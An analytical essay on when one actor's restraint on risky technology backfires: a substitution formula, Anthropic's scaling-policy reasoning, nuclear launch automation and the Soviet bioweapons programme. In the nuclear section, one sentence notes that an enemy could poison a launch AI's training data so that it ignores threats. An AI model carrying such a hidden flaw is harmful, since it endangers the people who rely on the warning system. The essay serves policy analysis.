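# When one country's restraint on risky AI leaves the field to less careful rivals

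## The argument and the quantities that decide it

Unilateral restraint is a decision by one country or company to give up or slow a risky activity without any promise that others will do the same. Governments have faced this choice over weapons and hazardous research, and companies over contracts and products they thought dangerous. In the 2020s it became an ongoing dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, compete to build the most capable systems. Any of these companies, known as frontier developers, could slow down or stop. The usual objection is that less careful people elsewhere would continue the work, so the world would get the same technology with more accidents.

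Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has stated this objection more fully than most, because it uses the objection to justify its own existence. The company believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet it builds AI anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls this a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than "cede that ground" to companies that care less about safety.

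Part of the case concerns research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a company that held back too much would be studying the wrong systems. In the same passage, it admitted that research done for safety might also speed up the release of dangerous technology.

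For some years, however, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable, committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says this included a promise to pause if the protections were not ready in time. In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved away from that commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In June 2026 the company said that a pause by a single firm would be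 easy to carry out and would mostly change who was in the lead, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states the argument's factual premise bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he writes, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". American companies and officials have the same worry about China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it weighed heavily in that year's dispute over whether to slow AI down.

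The argument holds only if others take up a good part of what the abstainer gives up and do more harm with it than the abstainer would have. The required amount of each can be calculated.

### The backfire test

Take an activity that comes in countable units, such as flights, or uses of a piece of software. Let the actor who is thinking of abstaining cause expected harm rA with each unit, and let whoever steps in cause rB. The substitution share, s, is the fraction of the forgone activity that others then carry out. It is 0 if nobody does and 1 if they replace all of it. When the first actor abstains, harm of rA per unit disappears and harm of s times rB takes its place. The counterfactual effect of abstaining, meaning the difference between what happens if the actor abstains and what would have happened otherwise, is therefore:

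change in total harm per unit = s × rB − rA

Abstaining backfires when this number is above zero, which is the same as:

s > rA / rB

The fraction on the right is the risk ratio. The lower it is, the more careful the abstainer was relative to its rivals, and the less substitution it takes for restraint to do damage.

Suppose a company's system causes 2 accidents in every 1,000 uses and its competitor's causes 3. The risk ratio is 2/3, so restraint increases accidents only if the competitor picks up more than 67% of the use the company gives up. If the competitor's system causes 10 accidents per 1,000 uses, the ratio is 0.2 and the threshold falls to 20%. Over 100,000 uses, the company would cause 200 accidents by going ahead. The table shows how many accidents would occur if it abstained.

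| Share of use that others take up | Accidents if they cause 3 per 1,000 | Accidents if they cause 10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 200 |
| 50% | 150 | 500 |
| 67% | 200 | 667 |
| 100% | 300 | 1,000 |

If each accident kills one person, the same act of restraint at 50% substitution either saves 50 lives or leads to 300 more deaths, depending only on how unsafe the competitor is. People who argue about restraint in general terms tend to focus on whether "someone else will do it", but that settles very little until we know how much worse the someone else would be.

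If the replacement is no more dangerous than the abstainer, the risk ratio is 1 or higher. Since s cannot exceed 1, restraint cannot backfire on this test, though it may achieve nothing. If replacement is complete, abstaining does harm whenever the abstainer would have been even slightly more careful than its replacement. Amodei's "nearly as fast" places AI close to complete replacement, where the argument is strongest.

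But the delay implied by "nearly as fast" affects the test differently for different harms. Where accidents accumulate with use, delay counts as incomplete substitution. If competitors need four months to fill the gap, they replace two thirds of the first year's use, which at 2 accidents against 3 is exactly the break-even point. Where the feared harm is a single catastrophe that comes with building the technology at all, a four-month delay only postpones it, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei himself wants to gain time of this kind, but by slowing rivals. He argues that democracies can gain a buffer of a few years at most by denying authoritarian states the chips they need, and can use it to build more carefully. In the terms used here, he proposes to lower s through chip controls and then restrain a little.

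An actor deciding whether to abstain has to estimate its own rA, and it has an incentive to estimate in its own favour. Suppose each of three developers believes that it causes 2 accidents per 1,000 uses, that the others cause 3, and that the others would replace it entirely if it withdrew. All three conclude that they should carry on. They cannot all be right, because the least careful of them could only be replaced by developers at least as careful, so its withdrawal would reduce total harm or leave it unchanged. Anthropic's version of the argument is vulnerable to this bias. The company may well be more careful than its competitors, but it also profits if the answer is to go ahead, and Askell and colleagues say that commercial success is central to its mission.

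The test also assumes that competitors' level of care stays fixed, which may be wrong. Suppose the first company has 100,000 uses at 2 accidents per 1,000, and competitors already have 300,000 at 3 per 1,000. The total is 1,100 accidents. If the company withdraws and competitors take over all of its use, the total rises to 1,200, as the test predicts. But if competitors become more careful with less pressure to compete, and their rate falls to 2.5, the total is 1,000. Restraint then reduces accidents even though all of the company's use went to more dangerous competitors. If their rate instead rises to 3.5, restraint increases accidents once they take over about 14% of the forgone use, compared with 67% when their rate stayed at 3. A small change in care matters this much because it applies to everything competitors do, including what they were already doing. Whether competition makes everyone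 more or less careful is a question for formal models of racing and for experiments.

### How many rivals there are

The substitution share is easier to guess at when one knows how many others could step in. Suppose there are n of them and each takes up the activity with chance p, independently of the rest. The chance that a given one stays out is 1 − p, the chance that they all stay out is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

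1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 30%, a single rival steps in 30% of the time. The chance that at least one rival steps in rises to 51% with two rivals, 83% with five, and 97% with ten, even though each rival is no more likely to step in.

If whoever steps in replaces the whole activity, this probability is also the expected value of s, so we can use it to find how many rivals it takes for restraint to backfire on average. At 2 accidents against 3, the threshold is 67%, so three rivals are not enough (66%) but four are (76%). At 2 against 10, one rival is enough.

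The formula comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which addresses a slightly different problem. In its model, several agents all want the common good, and each estimates, with some random error, whether an initiative would be good or bad. If the initiative is bad, most of them will see that, but the more agents there are, the likelier it is that at least one overestimates it enough to go ahead. In the paper's geoengineering example, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm, and the temperature drops for everybody. If errors have a typical size of 1 and the initiative's true value is −1, then with four agents there is about a 50% chance that at least one goes ahead.

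Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. The argument about careless rivals depends on the opposite assumption, that it matters who develops the AI. The paper's formula still applies, because it only gives the chance that somebody acts, but its recommendation does not carry over as easily. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an agent who is alone in favour of acting be slower to act, whereas a developer who fears being replaced treats others' readiness to act as a reason to go first.

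The other assumption is that rivals decide independently, and the formula can be badly wrong when they don't. Rivals often depend on the same supplier, answer to the same regulator or watch the same evidence. Suppose that half the time a shared obstacle, such as a missing component, stops all of them, and that otherwise each has a 60% chance of going ahead. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five goes ahead is now 49%, not the 83% the formula gives. If the rivals always acted together, the chance would stay at 30% however many there were. The formula can also give too low a figure. Rivals who want a market with room for only one may go ahead because the others have not, and then at least one is almost certain to enter.

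An agreement is the most deliberate way to make choices correlated. In 1974, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. Many laboratories could have broken the moratorium, but it held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 worked out guidelines for resuming the research. If someone had estimated its chances by multiplying together each laboratory's probability of complying, as though the decisions were independent, the moratorium would have looked hopeless.

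Sometimes one party's refusal is enough to stop an action. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can block a resolution however many other members support it. Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as the reverse of their problem, because the most pessimistic party decides for all. The substitution share is then zero for any n.

### Local uses, markets and contests

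How much substitution to expect depends a great deal on what kind of activity it is.

Some uses are local, meaning that both the harm and the benefit stay where the system runs. A welfare agency that uses an algorithm to pick out claimants for fraud investigation may accuse innocent people, and those people live in its own country. If it switches the algorithm off, an agency abroad does not start investigating those claimants. The foreign agency may run a worse algorithm, but it would have done that anyway. The substitution share is therefore zero, and restraint removes all of the algorithm's harm. The agency still has to ask what it will use instead. If its human investigators wrongly accuse 4 people in every 1,000 where the algorithm accused 2, and they take over all the cases, then switching it off doubles the number of false accusations. The agency also has to count the benefits it loses,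 because the test covers only harms and a system may do enough good to be worth keeping. What other countries do does not affect the answers to these questions.

In a market use, a buyer who is turned away can go to another supplier. Arms sales are the old example, and selling access to an AI model is a newer one. Substitution can range from slight to nearly total, depending on how many other suppliers there are, how good their products are and what they charge. Some buyers will give up or make do with less, so it is seldom safe to assume that rivals will make every sale the abstainer refuses. The backfire test fits market uses best, because how careful a replacement supplier is depends mostly on that supplier, and the abstainer can try to find this out before deciding.

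In a contest, one side's gain is the other's loss. Armed forces are in a contest, and so are companies that expect a lasting advantage to go to whoever arrives first. The rivals are already doing the risky activity, so a side that abstains loses position relative to them, which "replacement" doesn't quite describe. The test leaves out this harm, and falling behind can be dangerous even if nobody ever has an accident. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will subjugate democracies is an example. Rivals are also most likely to change how careful they are in a contest, because the pressure on them depends on how close the other side is.

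Frontier AI belongs to two of these categories at once, which is one reason the debate over it remains unresolved. A developer that stops selling a chatbot is leaving a market, but if it stops training larger models, it is dropping out of a contest. Anthropic's phrases about ceding ground and setting the pace both refer to the contest. Evidence that customers switch quickly between chatbots therefore does not show that rivals would reach the next level of capability just as soon without the abstainer, since they might have been learning from its work or raising money on the strength of its success. Many government uses of AI are as local as the fraud algorithm, so a minister who defends one of them by pointing to China is using an argument that does not apply to it.

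### The causal claim and the moral one

"If I don't, someone else will" is a causal claim, but people usually say it to argue that going ahead is morally acceptable. Even if the claim is true, that conclusion needs a separate argument.

The classic discussion, *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* by the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he turned it down. Some defenders of British arms sales to South Africa reasoned the same way. Glover points out that the excuse, if sound, would also cover hired killers and police torturers, because someone else is always willing to do those jobs. Still, he thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions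 by their results.

Glover's own answer is that refusing has effects beyond the job itself. A scientist who refuses can look for useful work that the person who takes the post would probably not have done. Refusal on principle may also shift colleagues' opinions a little. It may even start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each refusal makes the next one easier, as each sale of a failing currency encourages others to sell. A refusal can therefore lower p for everybody else. Glover accepts that these side effects might be very small for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, and then the excuse stands for someone who looks only at consequences. He contrasts this scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would have noticed. A government or a frontier developer is surely closer to Russell, so the side effects of its choice should be larger, for better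 or worse.

The main opposing reply is that consequences are not all that matters. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, imagined a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to let nineteen go if he will shoot one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept, though he did not say that he should refuse. He argued that what a person himself does, as distinct from what happens, matters to his integrity, and that someone who treats his own revulsion as just one more bad consequence to weigh has lost part of himself. By the same reasoning, the scientist may have good reason to keep out of the weapons laboratory even if the weapons get made on schedule. Glover replied that a person who puts clean hands first generally leaves others to suffer for it, and that we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still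 not think the refusal was right.

The reply has some force for an individual asked to do something monstrous. It seems weaker for a company or a state, which has no revulsion to betray and acts on behalf of people who will bear the consequences. But the distinction behind it still holds. Even a developer that is right about s and the risk ratio has shown only that the world would be no better if it stopped, not that the harm its own systems do is someone else's fault. Anthropic appears to accept this. Askell and colleagues say that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and they describe the company's strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. They add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

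## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of any decision to use their nuclear weapons. Russia and China had made no similar promise. The three governments seem to have lost very little by giving up this use of AI before their rivals did, because a rival that automated its own launch decisions would gain almost no advantage over them.

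### What the governments promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their joint commitment on 29 July 2022, just before a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) promises "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), released on 27 October, repeats the promise for American forces, pledging to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions in all cases.

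The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the final order to the warnings and assessments that reach a president. But the promise only requires a person to take part in each critical step. Software can still be used in all of them, and neither sentence mentions AI. The three governments also described the commitment as long-standing policy, so they gave up an option they had not been using and apparently did not want.

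In April 2023 a group of members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In December 2024 President Biden signed the defence authorisation act for 2025, which includes a milder statement of policy with no penalty attached. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" carry out a president's decision.

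China made a similar commitment next. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This wording is narrower than the Western one because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it.

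The General Assembly text is a resolution that Mexico proposed in 2025. It demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which those systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It has no legal force. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents listed in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

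The Western governments' reasons for their votes suggest that they were not retreating from their 2022 commitment. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution gave too little weight to the benefits of AI, then restated the commitment almost word for word. The American pledge had thus survived the change to Donald Trump's administration. Russia's objection was more fundamental. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "premature" and said that commitments would be "speculative" while states had no agreed definition of AI or of human control. Russia has made no pledge comparable to the Western one, although its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

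The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of such weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

### What automation would buy and what could go wrong

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. Satellites and radars need several minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and officers need more to brief the president. An automated system could save most of the remaining time. It could fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them, and ensure retaliation even if the first strike killed everyone with the authority to order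 it.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States consider an AI system with response decisions settled in advance. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to respond, perhaps to the point where no human process could keep up. Under ordinary deterrence theory, an enemy might gamble on a surprise attack if it believed it could kill the American leadership before anyone gave an order, but the gamble would be pointless if the order no longer depended on the leadership.

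The main danger is a false alarm. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. A machine programmed to treat satellite warnings as real would have passed this one on or acted on it.

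Modern AI would probably handle that error better, but its reliability in a real attack is very hard to establish in advance. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that there is little data to train or test such a system on, so one that does well in simulations may still fail in use. An enemy might also corrupt the training data, for example to make the system ignore certain threats, and the damage could stay hidden until a crisis.

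Keeping a person in the loop doesn't remove these dangers. People under pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends, a habit known as automation bias, and Mennesson and Harjani warn that an AI model's advice can look more objective than a human assessment. An officer with four minutes to confirm a recommendation and no independent way to check it satisfies the 2022 promise without adding much judgement. Switzerland voted for the UN resolution as a whole but abstained on a paragraph about technical failures. Its delegate said the wording might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

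### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automation than the United States. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. David Hoffman, an American journalist, described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on accounts from former Soviet officers. The leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the high command and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew would launch rockets that flew across the country transmitting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew and rejected it.

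In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know how Russia has changed it since. The original system was not AI in Mennesson and Harjani's sense, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought the system made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if warheads landed. This is probably the best argument for automating part of a nuclear response, and it is better than the argument from speed. But it applies only to a system that waits for explosions. Saving the land-based missiles would require automation that fires on the warning itself, which would remove the delay Yarynich valued.

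### What a rival's automation would take

Launch automation doesn't fit the usual pattern of a military contest. If Russia handed its launch decision to a machine, the United States would have the same number of warheads, and the same number would survive an attack. Russia would not be taking over launches that America had declined to make, so the substitution share in the backfire test is close to zero. But launch automation is not a purely local use, because it would put Americans in more danger from a Russian launch triggered by a false alarm.

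If a rival lets a machine decide when to launch, copying it would be a mistake, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each side has one serious false alarm every ten years, and that people wrongly launch on 1 in 1,000 of them and a machine on 1 in 50. Each year, a side that relies on people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war by accident, and a side that relies on a machine has a 20 in 10,000 chance. The combined risk is about 2 in 10,000 if both rely on people, 21 in 10,000 if only the rival automates, and 40 in 10,000 if both do. The rival's automation leaves the other side in much more danger than before, but copying it would nearly double that danger.

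A country is more likely to push its rival to automate launch decisions by automating its own than by holding back, though restraint could still backfire in this way. Soviet planners built Perimeter because they feared an American strike on their leadership, and they would have had more to fear if the United States had been able to launch faster.

Automation might also make a deliberate attack less likely, which could in principle justify the extra accidents. With these figures, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 19 in 10,000. If that chance is already below 19 in 10,000, automation would add more risk than it removed even if it prevented every deliberate attack. A machine that wrongly launched on only 1 false alarm in 500 would add just 1 in 10,000 to the risk, making automation far easier to justify. The dispute therefore depends partly on the machine's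 error rate, which nobody can measure.

The risk a country takes by keeping AI out of launch decisions depends partly on how well its forces can survive without automation. The U.S. Department of Defense says that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces are "postured to withstand an initial attack". This is mainly because an enemy cannot destroy missile submarines at sea without finding them. In the scenarios that worry American officials most, the department expects there to be "time for full deliberation".

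Submarines only partly answer Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because a surviving crew still needs an order. Governments rely on people to provide one. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The United States has a line of succession and airborne command posts. These arrangements might fail, but so might an automated system, which, unlike a sealed letter, could mistake sunlight for a missile.

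A state with few nuclear weapons that would survive an attack has more reason to automate their launch. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry this out. The threat could help the country in a confrontation, since an opponent may back down if North Korea seems unable to stop itself. This is the clearest way a rival's automation could put an abstaining country at a disadvantage. But the abstaining country would not remove the disadvantage by building a similar system, because then neither side could stop. AI that helped a rival find submarines would be far more serious, because it would threaten the forces that make restraint possible. The 2022 promises do not cover that use.

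### Whether the declarations moved China

China's statement came a little over two years after the Western ones. In between, on 2 May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said the United States would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Pakistan has also endorsed the principle, according to a passage from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). The sequence resembles Glover's spiral of refusals.

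But China had its own reasons. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Communist Party keeps tight control of its arsenal, so Xi may have given up nothing by making the statement. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a document from a Seoul summit on military AI that used the fuller Western wording and that about 60 states supported. Two months later it accepted a narrower sentence in a meeting with the American president. Russia had received the same public invitation and made no pledge, which shows at least that the declarations alone were not enough.

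Drafts from the negotiations would help settle the question if they showed who proposed the sentence and what the Chinese side resisted. Chinese military documents would be better evidence if they allowed for automated launch before 2022 and ruled it out afterwards. If the United States withdrew its pledge and China then dropped its own, that would also be informative. For now, American diplomacy probably explains why the sentence exists, and the earlier pledges made it easier for Washington to ask for it, but no public evidence shows that those pledges changed what China builds.

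Nobody outside these governments can check whether they keep their promises. Launch software runs on closed networks, and a switch from human approval to automatic launch would leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. In many arms agreements this would be a serious weakness, because a state that cheated would gain an advantage over those that complied. But automating launch would give a state so little advantage that each government can keep its promise without trusting the rest. They cannot, however, protect themselves from a rival's mistakes. In 2022 the Pentagon committed to commissioning an independent review of the safety of American nuclear weapons and warning systems, and Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, urged other nuclear states to do the same. If a Russian review found and fixed a fault in Russia's warning system, Americans would be safer even if they never heard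 about it.

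## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet Union did not. Over the next twenty years Soviet scientists built the largest germ-warfare programme any country has had, and an accident at one of its plants killed at least 66 people. The case counts against restraint only if the Soviet programme grew because the Americans had stopped. If the Soviet Union would have continued or expanded the programme for its own reasons, the damage would have been the same whatever the United States did.

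### What Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States renounced all use of biological weapons, including those meant to sicken people without killing them, and would confine its work to defences such as vaccines. His adviser Henry Kissinger set out these terms in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Nixon did not make the decision conditional on Soviet actions. In February 1970 he extended it to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. American stocks at the time included more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified record. The government destroyed its biological stocks in 1971 and 1972.

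Nixon still let American scientists study "those offensive aspects" of germs that they had to understand to defend against them, and the CIA was to keep monitoring other countries' programmes. The research exception was sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to tell such research from weapons work.

The reasons for the decision were mostly practical. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council summarised a review by the agencies concerned and found that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could predict how far they would spread. They would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war, and the United States would take too long to detect a germ attack and strike back in kind for the reply to matter. The weapons were fairly cheap, but they decayed in storage. Replenishing the stock of wheat rust, a fungus for destroying crops, took 16 tons a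 year and cost $800,000. That was a trivial sum for the Pentagon, and the staff worried more about the political damage from keeping the weapons when the Vietnam War had turned much of the public against them.

The staff also noted that virtually any industrial country could make such weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was lobbying his former colleague Kissinger, thought this was the main reason to stop. The United States already had nuclear weapons that few countries could match. A cheap means of mass killing would mostly help countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal, so Americans had an interest in not developing cheap weapons that others could copy.

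Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed to keep only defensive research. When the Council met to decide, it spent most of its time on chemical weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. As with automated nuclear launch, American officials thought they hardly needed what they were giving up.

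### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had run its own programme since 1928. According to Leitenberg's submission to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of it at the end of 1971. A few months later Soviet diplomats signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The whole programme became illegal when the treaty took force in March 1975.

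Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise but answered to the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the weapons to deliver them, although its stocks still consisted of ordinary strains. The weapons were sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

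### The Sverdlovsk leak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, where the army had a plant that produced anthrax for weapons. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, so the machines ran for several hours without one. The wind carried the spores over a ceramics factory and the neighbourhoods beyond. The amount released may have been as little as several milligrams. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives a commonly used count of 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, and witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so an exact figure is probably impossible to establish.

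Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the military plant, and the two governments argued about it for more than a decade. Meselson had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, where they interviewed survivors and victims' families to work out where each person had been during the day. Meselson and his colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant to the edge of the city. Farther out along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have caused deaths along the path of the wind. Tissue samples from the autopsies, which Russian pathologists had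 hidden, also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The Sverdlovsk leak is the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the treaty took force, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, though there were almost certainly others. The American programme had not always been careful either. Its staff had sprayed imitation germs at Washington's National Airport and dropped light bulbs full of them in the New York subway. Still, nothing like Sverdlovsk happened in the United States, and it seems fair to treat the Soviet Union as the less careful of the two.

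The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk are poor evidence that American restraint backfired. The Soviet army converted an infantry school there into a biological plant in the late 1940s, and its first scientists started work in 1949, twenty years before Nixon's announcement. People in the city were already living beside the plant in 1969. To count the deaths against American restraint, one would have to show that the plant made more anthrax, or made it less safely, because the Americans had renounced biological weapons.

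### Why the programme grew

Nobody outside Russia has seen the documents that would settle why Soviet leaders chose to expand the programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, but the scientists were not cleared to know, and the book lists the programme's motives among its unresolved questions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest reconstruction. It relies a good deal on inference, but most of the causes it identifies lie inside the Soviet Union.

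By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev had backed, had crippled Soviet genetics for a generation. Many generals thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, and one former Biopreparat scientist recalled that the military command had considered closing the programme. Zilinskas credits two men with its revival. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who had influence with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for modern biology and saw that the party was more willing to pay for weapons than for medicines. He reportedly said, "Offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, wanted to save it. The Soviet army was also skirmishing with China along their long border, and many of the scientists later named China as the intended target.

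None of these pressures came from the American decision, though some came from earlier American activity. In August 1967 the Soviet party and government issued a secret decree ordering preparations for chemical and biological warfare. They believed the United States, which was still making biological weapons, had an extensive and successful programme. Former Soviet planners told interviewers in the early 1990s that their new weapons were largely reactions to American ones. If the Americans had gone on to make genetically engineered germs, Smirnov would have had real evidence to show the doubters.

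Zilinskas suggests that for a while Nixon's decision strengthened the Soviet officers who saw no need for biological weapons, since the Americans had just reached the same conclusion. If so, American restraint held the Soviet programme back a little, but other forces outweighed it.

The American renunciation could have encouraged the Soviet programme, because a secret weapon is worth more against an opponent who has stopped working on the same thing. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet General Staff was attracted by weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against, and the American withdrawal would have made that kind of surprise easier to achieve. But this motive does not fit well with what Soviet officials were telling their own people, that the Americans had never stopped.

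### What Soviet officials believed

In compulsory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former American weapons buildings that the US government was turning into cancer laboratories, and the health minister who led them complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas believes that the heads of the intelligence services knew the American programme had closed but did not necessarily tell their subordinates. Smirnov probably argued that the work had moved to universities and private companies, a claim that was very hard to disprove.

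American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to pass on the story that the United States had secretly kept an offensive programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) identifies the agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year.

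How much the story mattered is disputed, and Leitenberg's own accounts differ. His 2012 book with Zilinskas calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and he noted that the Central Committee documents available to him never mention the American story. Those documents date from 1986 to 1992, however, so they are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. The two positions may be compatible, since a false report could have led officials to make more anthrax without being the reason for the whole programme.

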